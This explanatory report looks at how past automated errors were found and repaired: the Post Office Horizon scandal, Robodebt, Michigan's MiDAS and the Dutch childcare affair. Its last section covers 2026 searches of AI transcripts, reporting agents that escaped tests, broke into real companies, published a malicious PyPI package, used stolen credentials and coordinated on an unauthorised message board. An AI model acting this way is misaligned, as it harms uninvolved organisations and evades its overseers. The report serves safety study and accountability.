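Where Fujitsu did make such comparisons, it could find affected branches quickly. In February 2013 a branch reported a wrong balance. Within three days Fujitsu had traced the error to old data that the software should have deleted but reused a year later. The audit trail still held the correct transactions, so staff could recalculate the right figure. They identified 14 affected branches, including some that had never complained. The largest loss was £9,799.88. But two branches had reported the same problem a year earlier, and the Post Office had written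 off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate.

The Dalmellington fault was also easy to search for once somebody understood it. Each pouch of cash was supposed to have a unique number, so Fujitsu looked for numbers that Horizon had recorded twice. It found 112 possible cases over almost six years. Staff or sub-postmasters had corrected 108 of them at the time, apparently without realising that they had a common cause. Two of the remaining four involved pouches that really did share a number. On the evidence before the court, no sub-postmaster was left with a loss from this fault, but the Post Office had been defending a system that contained it for five years.

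### Entries that someone else could make

During the High Court case it emerged that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fraser found that an inserted transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it.

Fujitsu's ability to make entries under a sub-postmaster's name weakened the log as evidence, even in branches that Fujitsu had never touched. If only the sub-postmaster and her staff could make those entries, a prosecutor could argue that one of them must have made a false one. Because Fujitsu could make an identical entry, that conclusion also needed proof that Fujitsu had not done so, and the proof would have to come from Fujitsu. A strict ban on altering the archive would not have helped, because the archive would have preserved the false entry. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes,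 has the same limitation unless it also identifies who wrote each entry. AI transcripts raise a similar problem if an agent or its provider can change them.

Fujitsu also had money at stake. *Prosecutions and Appeals* (2021), a working paper on the scandal, reports evidence that Fujitsu sometimes classed unexplained problems as user error, which spared it penalties under its contract. Fraser did not decide whether the prospect of penalties had influenced Fujitsu's staff. He found that Fujitsu had altered some accounts remotely, but it is unknown how many shortfalls came from such changes.

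### How the sub-postmasters got the error records

Fujitsu kept two kinds of records that could have helped a defendant show that the software was at fault. It opened a file called a PEAK when the helpline passed on a technical problem, and described recurring problems in a Known Error Log. The Court of Appeal knew of no case before the High Court litigation in which the Post Office had disclosed either.

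A note from 2010 shows that some staff understood the consequences of disclosing bugs. It describes a bug then affecting about 40 branches and considers three ways of dealing with it. One was for Fujitsu to change the branches' figures. Another was to correct the amounts through the usual refund process, which the note warned might reveal to branches "that Horizon can lose data". The note also raised concerns about legal cases then under way. Days before Misra's trial, Fujitsu and the Post Office were discussing this bug, but nobody told her lawyers. The bug had not affected the older version of Horizon at her branch, though the Post Office has since accepted that it should have disclosed the bug.

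In August 2010 a senior manager considered an independent review of Horizon and warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. He thought a sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all its prosecutions and raise questions about past ones. The Post Office did not commission a review until 2012.

In July 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke advised that Fujitsu's main witness had failed to mention bugs he knew about. By then, the Post Office had agreed to hold a weekly call to gather reports of faults in one place. Clarke soon heard that someone had ordered the destruction of minutes from one of these calls, and that some staff did not want minutes taken at all. He explained that the duty to disclose information applied even if nobody had written it down.

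The records came out because more than 500 sub-postmasters sued together, with an investor paying their legal costs. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log, and disclosed thousands more entries in October 2019, after the trial ended. With the log and the PEAKs, the claimants' expert could show that faults recurred across branches and years. Fraser identified 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts and found evidence that 22 had a lasting effect. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". He also criticised the Post Office for relying on management summaries when the audit data was far better evidence.

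The litigation was an expensive way to obtain records that the Post Office could have requested under its contract with Fujitsu. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went to their lawyers and funder. The government later set up a separate scheme to compensate them properly.

### Quashing convictions by statute

Fraser's findings opened the way to criminal appeals. *More Horizon convictions quashed* (New Law Journal, 2021) reports that 57 people had appealed successfully by July 2021. The Court of Appeal did not count missing files against the appellants. Few papers survived from Pamela Lock's 2001 case, but the court quashed her conviction after the Post Office accepted that Horizon evidence might have been essential to it.

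Even so, by January 2024 the courts had quashed only about 100 of more than 900 convictions. Some people had lost their papers, and others had died or wanted nothing more to do with courts. That month a television drama made the scandal a national issue.

The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May, without anyone having to apply. A conviction qualified if the Post Office or the ordinary public prosecutors had brought the case, and if it was for an offence such as theft, fraud or false accounting, allegedly committed between September 1996 and December 2018 by someone working in a branch that used Horizon. Nobody had to show that Horizon evidence had played any part in the conviction. Scotland passed its own Act.

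Critics objected that the Act would clear some guilty people. In its April 2021 judgment, the Court of Appeal had rejected 3 of 42 appeals, including Wendy Cousins's. Prosecutors said that she had cashed customers' benefit cheques, put the same cheques through again later and kept the money. Their evidence included customers' statements that the dates stamped on their cheques did not match their visits. The Act did not clear Cousins, because it excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, but it would have cleared someone who faced an equally strong case and had never appealed. The Post Office's lawyers had told ministers that they would expect to oppose more than 300 further appeals.

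The other objection was constitutional. Courts decide whether a conviction is safe, and if Parliament can overturn hundreds of their decisions for a popular cause, it might later do so for a worse cause.

The government accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people, but argued that leaving hundreds of innocent people convicted was worse, since individual appeals would take years and many victims were old or unwilling to apply. It described the Act as an exceptional response that set no precedent. To claim compensation, people had to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence, and they risked prosecution if they lied. This requirement protects public money but does not reinstate a conviction that was wrongly quashed.

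The government was right that case-by-case appeals were too slow, but Britain could have followed Massachusetts and made prosecutors identify the convictions they could still prove. That would have required a prosecutor independent of the Post Office and a search of hundreds of old files, many incomplete.

A class defined by statute can also leave people out. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and the Act does not cover them. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that they were still waiting for the department's own review.

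### Compensation

Sub-postmasters claim from different schemes depending on what happened to them. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), the latest official count, gives the totals:

| Scheme | Mainly for | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People with shortfalls who had no conviction and did not sue | £1,026 million |
| Shortfall Scheme Appeals | People who think their shortfall settlement was too low | £17 million |
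| Group Litigation Order Scheme | People who sued in the High Court | £235 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions the 2024 Acts quashed | £319 million |
| Overturned Convictions (closed) | People who won appeals | £68 million |

Redress payments total about £1,666 million, paid to over 13,300 people, most of whom received their money after November 2024. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 29 November 2024* (2024) records £499 million paid to just over 3,300 claimants by then, four and a half years after the shortfall scheme opened. About 60 people a month received money over that period, compared with about 500 a month over the next 20 months.

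Fixed offers probably explain much of the increase. Claimants can now accept £75,000 for shortfalls, or £600,000 for a quashed conviction, without proving what they lost. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead, and a generous payment to one claimant does not reduce another's. These arrangements avoid the main unfairness of the American foreclosure payments.

Some people are still waiting for their Horizon shortfall claims to be settled. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported in June that a parliamentary committee had set a year-end target for clearing the remaining claims and wanted Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately.

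The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, criticised the Post Office and its advisers for being needlessly adversarial in their early offers, which led some people to settle for too little. It recommended free legal advice for claimants and a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by the state. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that claims have remained slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's own approach as well as its lawyers. An organisation that has denied a fault for years may not be the best judge of what its victims are owed.

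### Capture, where almost nothing survives

In the 1990s, before Horizon, some branches did their accounts with Capture, a program that ran on a computer in the branch and had no central archive like Fujitsu's. A government-commissioned investigation concluded in 2024 that Capture had probably caused shortfalls too. But the 2024 Act covers only Horizon, so each person convicted over Capture has to appeal separately.

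Patricia Owen, a sub-postmistress in Kent, was convicted of theft in 1998 and died in 2003. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent her case to the Court of Appeal in 2025. An important piece of evidence was a report criticising Capture that an expert had written for her defence in 1998 and that had recently turned up in a garage.

Compensation depends less on such luck. A scheme for Capture users opened in October 2025 and had paid over £8.5 million by July 2026, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). An independent panel considers each claimant's account and any remaining documents, then chooses from a range of set payments. The panel can do this without reconstructing the branch's books, but an appeal court still needs a reason to find a particular conviction unsafe.

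## Automated benefit decisions in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

Like the Post Office, welfare agencies have treated a figure from a computer as a debt that the person must disprove. Australia did this between July 2015 and November 2019 under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In the judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Michigan and the Netherlands made comparable mistakes in the same decade, and each repaired them differently.

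### How averaging created a debt

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records income by the year. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, compared the two sets of figures to look for overpayments. According to *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the effort to remedy Robodebt, before 2015 staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk mismatches a year. They could ask employers for pay records, and spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights only as a last resort. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the agency usually left claimants to explain the mismatch and averaged their income for any period they could not document.

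A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar earned. One woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income and correctly receives $6,500.

The tax office knows only that she earned $26,000 that year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 each, and the calculation for the 13 fortnights on benefit becomes:

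Reduction per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

Alleged overpayment = 13 × $450 = $5,850

She owes nothing, but to clear herself she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. If she earned $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the correct benefit would be $450 and then $500. Averaging gives her $100 in each, which is within the free allowance, so she appears entitled to the full $1,000. An averaged debt is therefore not a reliable guide to the true one, and correcting it requires finding out when the person was paid.

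### Finding the averaged debts

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone. Services Australia then had to find the existing debts that relied on such data. Its system had no field showing how each debt was calculated, so staff had to examine them one by one.

Averaging leaves a run of identical earnings, such as 13 fortnights at exactly $1,000, so the agency looked for these runs in the data. It started with debts where such a run covered at least 90% of the period, then moved to those with a shorter run, and finally to those with none. Because a steady wage produces the same pattern, staff still had to compare the entries with the tax data and read any notes on file. They sorted the debts into wholly averaged, partly averaged and not averaged. They also set aside debts where the claimant had supposedly agreed that the average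 was accurate. Manthorpe doubted that this agreement meant much, because a person could confirm her annual pay without realising what the agency would do with it. The government eventually refunded these debts too.

In February 2020 the agency expanded its list to include debts from the year before the online system opened and others that its searches had missed. It found more than 97,000 further averaged debts among them. By August it had identified 525,648 averaged debts, about 70% of all the debts raised under the programme. Nearly a fifth of the averaged debts were not in the original search.

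Misclassification was probably a smaller problem. The agency estimated that it might have missed 2,000 to 6,000 averaged debts, which would mean it found about 99% of them. But Manthorpe could not tell how it had made that estimate. Staff had also recorded a category for each debt without noting the evidence for it, which made their work hard to check. The accounting firm KPMG considered the process reasonable given the technology and data, but reported that the agency had accepted a high risk of missing some debts.

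The search was substantially complete by May 2020, about six months after it began. In the meantime, the agency kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it. Manthorpe thought it should have paused all the debts at once, since a temporary pause on a valid debt does little harm. Services Australia answered that its software could not pause one type of debt by itself. If a person owed several debts, the system divided repayments among them according to an internal ranking. Staff therefore froze the averaged debts by hand, one person at a time. Even then, 5,833 people were still paying through arrangements such as direct debits, which only they could cancel.

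### Refunds without applications

On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund what people had paid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and cancel whatever they still owed. Services Australia had bank details for people who were still receiving benefits, so from July it paid them without waiting for an application or a reply. Former claimants had to confirm their details online, but there was no deadline. The agency checked their addresses and contacted them by letter, text and phone. By November it had dealt with most of those affected.

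Claimants who had sent in payslips after receiving an averaged debt still got nothing if the agency had recalculated the debt without averaging. Excluding them was reasonable if the new figure was right and the agency had collected no more than that. But the later settlement includes a category for people from whom the government had collected more than the recalculated debt.

People who had appealed their debts could be worse off than people who had not. About 2,000 averaged debts, belonging to around 1,400 people, had gone to a tribunal. The agency at first told staff not to refund anyone whose appeal had not fully succeeded, because it could not change a tribunal's decision. Manthorpe objected that the tribunal had ruled before the government changed its policy. The agency later told staff to refer such cases to a specialist team.

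The refund also covered only debts from July 2015 onward, although officials had used averaging for decades. In small samples of earlier compliance work, the agency found that 17% of cases from 2009 and 24% from 2011 had led to debts calculated by averaging. It did not explain how it had chosen the samples. Anyone with an older debt had to request a review. The agency had no plan to write to people whose newer debts it had classified as ineligible, so a person whose debt it had misclassified might keep waiting for a refund. Manthorpe recommended that the agency write to everyone who would not get a refund.

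### The settlements of 2021 and 2026

The refunds did not compensate people for the harm the debts caused. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that some victims went without food or fell into extreme debt, and some died by suicide. A first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added about $112 million. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50.

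A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents included evidence that government lawyers had raised concerns about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Two claimants applied to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, without admitting liability. The total consists of $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. A company that had funded the litigation asked for $71.25 million of the compensation, and Beach allowed it $35 million.

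Eligible people can choose between two kinds of payment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave provisional ranges for the fixed payments, and Beach approved sums at the top of both ranges.

| | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,750 if the government collected money it was not owed, otherwise $1,000 | Financial loss, up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience, up to $50,000 for personal injury, and sometimes more for aggravated harm |
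| Evidence | None for the larger payment, proof of some loss for the smaller | Proof of each loss and its cause, with medical evidence for an injury |
| Expected payment | October 2026 to March 2027 | From mid-2028 |

The dates come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. A close relative can also claim if a debt contributed to someone's death and the death caused the relative a psychiatric illness. These claims must go through individual assessment.

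Unlike the first settlement, the second required people to register, and only about 34% did. One objector had warned that vulnerable people would not realise they needed to register. Beach accepted that many of those affected probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy, but considered the rate neither impressive nor troubling. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

About 125,000 people have registered, so administration could cost up to $480 per person, or about 13 cents for every dollar of compensation. Garbutt-Young puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

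### Income apportionment and the missing field

Australia also has a much larger group of doubtful debts from a different method, called income apportionment, which was used from the early 1990s until December 2020. When Services Australia did not know in which fortnight someone had earned her wages, it could divide them evenly across two or more fortnights. If her payslip covered the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next, but she had done all the work in the second week, an even split put half her pay in the wrong fortnight. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman Releases Second Investigation Report* dates the Ombudsman's first public statement on the lawfulness of income apportionment to August 2023.

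The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, owed by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. The debts are 19 years old on average, and 97% are fully repaid. As with Robodebt, only a manual review can show which debts the method affected, but there are about seven times as many debts to examine as there were under Robodebt. The department said that recalculating them would take thousands of officials many years.

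The government made the method lawful retrospectively. A 2025 Act also set up a scheme that pays people for each affected debt. According to TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, a guide from Tasmania's council of social services, someone with a debt below $200 gets the full amount back. The payment is $200 for debts up to $1,999, $400 for debts up to $4,999, and $600 for anything larger. People must apply by 29 January 2027, or a year later in special circumstances. Accepting a payment ends their right to sue. CSMC (2026), a guide from a charity for single mothers, warns that applying does not cancel the debt and that Services Australia may start collecting it again.

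There is a reasonable argument for not recalculating the debts. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, said that apportionment often changed a debt only slightly and that up to a third of those affected ended up owing less. But the payments depend on the size of the debt, not the size of the error, so a person whose $1,500 debt was wrong by $10 receives the same $200 as someone who owed none of a $1,500 debt.

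A method tag, a field showing how the agency reached each decision, would have made the Robodebt and income apportionment debts much easier to correct. Manthorpe concluded that Services Australia should have recorded whether each debt relied on averaging and what other evidence supported it. Software can add such a field at almost no cost when it creates the debt. Because the records had no such field, Robodebt refunds had to wait for a six-month search. The government decided not to correct the income apportionment debts at all, partly because of the cost of searching for them.

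The tag also needs enough detail to show what the fault affected. Services Australia fully refunded debts based partly on averaged income, including any part supported by payslips. If it had marked each fortnight's income as reported, documented or averaged, it could have cancelled only the unsupported part. For the benefits agency with the biased language model, the system version in each decision record would serve as a tag, but it would not show which answers the bias had changed.

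### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar averaging error, but accused people of fraud as well as overpayment. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to identify suspected fraud and impose penalties, in many cases without an employee checking the result.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state's first, partial re-examination had found 93% of the findings wrong. The full review finished in August 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

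| Original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Mistakes still occurred when an investigator was involved. The lower reversal rate could mean that investigators caught some of them, or that they had received the stronger cases.

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that most of these claimants had received too much but had not intended to deceive it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a claimant's wages over a whole quarter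 and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed to be unemployed. Reviewers in effect presumed in the claimant's favour, reversing these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do.

The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. Many people whose findings it reversed received no money because it had never collected their penalties. In the earlier batch, it owed a refund in only 13% of reversals. The review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

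Compensation for the wider harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the court split 4–3. The court held for the first time that people could recover money from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, if state law gave them no other remedy.

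The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. The agency and the claimants' lawyers then had to compile a list of eligible people and their losses. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after MiDAS stopped making fraud findings by itself. By then, most of the roughly 40,000 people affected could no longer claim. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* explains that an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 people who qualified, 3,206 filed claims.

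### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the debts were often much larger, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked entitlement afterwards. For years it applied the rules so strictly that a parent who lacked proof of payment for a small part of the childcare fees might have to repay the whole year's benefit.

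From 2013 the administration used a risk-scoring model, trained on past applications, to estimate how likely new applications were to contain errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why the scores were high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

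A list of parents with high scores would not have identified all the victims. Officials suspected other parents because of the childcare agency they used, and the strict repayment rule also hurt families the model had never selected.

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised €30,000 to every parent who passed a brief initial check, regardless of their losses. Parents could then have a full reassessment, which could raise that amount but not lower it. They could also apply to a separate committee for losses beyond the standard compensation, such as a home or a career. Caseworkers had to reconstruct events from up to 15 years earlier, often with incomplete files. Parents who asked for their files could wait years, and some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

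Early in 2021 the usual estimate was about 26,000 affected parents. Almost 70,000 had applied when applications closed at the end of 2023, and officials have accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. The government had set aside about €500 million in 2020, but later estimated the total cost at more than ten times that. Flat payments of €30,000 to 40,000 parents come to €1.2 billion, so they explain only part of the cost. In 2025 officials were still deciding claims for additional losses.

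### Bulk repair or individual assessment

Bulk repair worked well for the Robodebt refunds because the debts had no legal basis, regardless of what each person had earned. The agency also knew how much it had collected from each person, so it could return the exact amount. Michigan had to determine whether each claimant had been overpaid and had meant to deceive the agency, which was harder and took until two years after the automated findings had stopped.

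Michigan could have saved much of that time by cancelling all 40,195 computer-only findings at once, as Massachusetts later did with drug convictions. This would have also cancelled about 6,000 findings that the review upheld. Reviewers could then have focused on the cases that involved an investigator, where they upheld more than half. An agency can divide its cases this way only if it has recorded how it decided each one and has tested a random sample from each group. Michigan's early figure of 93% came from a partial review and was higher than the final rate even for the computer-only cases.

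Bulk repair also reaches people who would never apply. Services Australia refunded current claimants automatically. In contrast, only 34% of eligible people registered for the second settlement, and 39% of those eligible in Michigan filed a claim. Some of the others may have thought the money was not worth the trouble, but many probably had moved or did not understand the notice.

This approach is less accurate. Under Robodebt, a person who had actually been overpaid could get a full refund if any of her debt relied on averaging. Services Australia kept the option of raising a new debt from better evidence, which would have reduced this inaccuracy but left people unsure whether they could keep the money. The income apportionment scheme is even less accurate, because nobody calculates how much the error cost the applicant.

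A refund or a small flat payment is also a poor remedy for an illness or a lost home. The agency has records of what it collected, but not of whether someone borrowed at high interest to pay or became ill from the stress. Only the person can supply that evidence, and somebody has to assess it, which adds more than a year to the wait under the second Robodebt settlement. The longer wait may still be worthwhile for someone with a serious injury, who could receive many times the fixed payment.

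Offering both a fixed payment and an individual assessment does not necessarily reduce the number of assessments. Dutch parents could take the €30,000 and still ask for a full reassessment, so the fixed payment got money to them sooner but did little to shorten the queue. Australians must choose one, and most of those who registered said they would take the fixed payment. That leaves far fewer claims to assess, but people who need money quickly may settle for much less than they lost.

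## The 2026 searches of past AI transcripts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Services Australia had to examine debts one by one because its database did not show how the software had calculated them. AI companies often have much fuller records of what their agents have done. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched stored transcripts to learn how their agents had behaved in cybersecurity tests and whether the agents had broken into real organisations. These appear to be the first large lookbacks on AI agents.

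The incidents happened in the companies' own test runs, but they harmed people who had no part in the tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests.

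### Three intrusions in 141,006 runs

In the tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Models attacked the same company in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

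The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's web application.

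Anthropic began its search on a Thursday, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, found all three incidents on Friday and sent notices on Monday. By contrast, the FBI's first task force took almost five years just to identify the defendants on death row. Anthropic's task was easier because its records were complete and searchable, and because it was fairly simple to check whether a run had reached a real outside system.

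By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A scheme that relied on complaints, like the one for British payment protection insurance, would therefore have missed both.

Anthropic had held the evidence since April without looking at it closely. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It does not give the sample's size, but a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Sampling is a poor way to find six runs among 141,006, though it can reveal a more common fault, such as one that affects 4% of benefit claims.

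### The missing transcripts

In July Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set from runs with internet access that the July search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company had relied on a search by AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

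The missing set contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

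The January transcript was not on the list of runs to check, so nobody reviewed it in the July search. That search found three of at least four incidents, and the earliest one it found came three months after the January incident. An inventory of which test environments were connected to the internet could have supplied a better list, but Anthropic did not know that these environments were connected. It discovered the omission only because it had to prepare the records for somebody else.

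### From 481 million transcripts to four incidents

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, logs from subagents (agents that do part of another agent's task), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

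A case can slip through at either stage, so the recall of the whole search is the product of the two:

recall = share of true cases that pass the filter × share of those that the reader recognises

Anthropic did not publish the search's error rates, but if the filter passed 95% of true cases and Claude recognised 90% of those, the search would find about 86%. The best available evidence is that the search found all four incidents it should have found. However, a search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result is compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents. The four incidents were also an easy test, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it ran the wider search, and all of them came from tests built by the same partner.

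Anthropic could test how many incidents its search misses by adding disguised copies of known incidents to the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. It could also compare the transcripts with network logs, which record outside connections independently of the transcripts. It reported neither check for the wider search. A baseline sample would be less useful because the four known incidents involved only seven runs, or one in every 69 million transcripts. Reviewers could read a million random transcripts and find nothing, even if the search had missed another dozen cases.

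Anthropic also cannot search transcripts it does not hold. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. METR, which also runs its own tests, reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). When many organisations use the same model, each may have to search its own records.

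### How resampling changed the explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than misalignment. The models had been wrongly told they had no internet access, and their reasoning text often described the real systems they found as part of a simulation. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable.

By September Anthropic had changed its view, mainly because it had tested the models' explanations instead of only reading them. One of its methods was resampling, which means running a model many times from a recorded point to measure how often it behaves in a given way. Researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, changed a piece of the evidence in it, and let the model continue. An AI grader counted how often the model still took the action. If a model had attacked only because the target seemed simulated, signs that the target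 was real should have made it attack less often.

Added signs that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. The researchers restarted it at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The signs raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of the runs with that statement it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

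The researchers also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in response to only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model could recognise the evidence but had interpreted it in a way that let it carry on.

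Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might behave more responsibly. The internal research model had looked better in July because it stopped after recognising a real company. But when the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

That figure leaves open whether the model would eventually have stopped. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it was still going after n stretches of ten would be 0.945ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If the decisions were closely linked, a model that failed to stop once might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

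Opus 4.7's problem was instead that it assumed it had permission and almost never checked. It already recognised that its target was a real company, so adding a record of the company's history barely changed how often it acted against the target (69% of runs without the record and 67% with it). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model did nothing beyond reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

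These differences affect where a lookback should search. If the fault was an open internet connection, it should cover every run that had one, but if Mythos 5 has a general tendency to explain away evidence that it should stop, other kinds of work could be affected too. In simulated coding tasks that the model could not complete within the rules, it tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. Its description of the 481 million transcripts does not mention customers' work, so the search provides little direct evidence about ordinary use.

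Resampling has limits. Another model often has to simulate the results of the restarted model's actions, and the simulated results may be unrealistic. The restarted model also sees the harmful steps already in its transcript, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts than in the absolute rates. Even perfect reruns would show how the model tends to behave from that point, but could not prove what led to the original action.

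Still, the experiments overturned a published explanation within six weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack and let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

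The investigators relied mainly on a copy of a message board that the agents had used to communicate without permission, and on a set of transcripts. OpenAI at first selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts.

They used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

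OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied more transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more only to an agent in the set. They could not trace the remaining message. Since they identified the agent behind 99 of the 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is about 95% to almost 100%.

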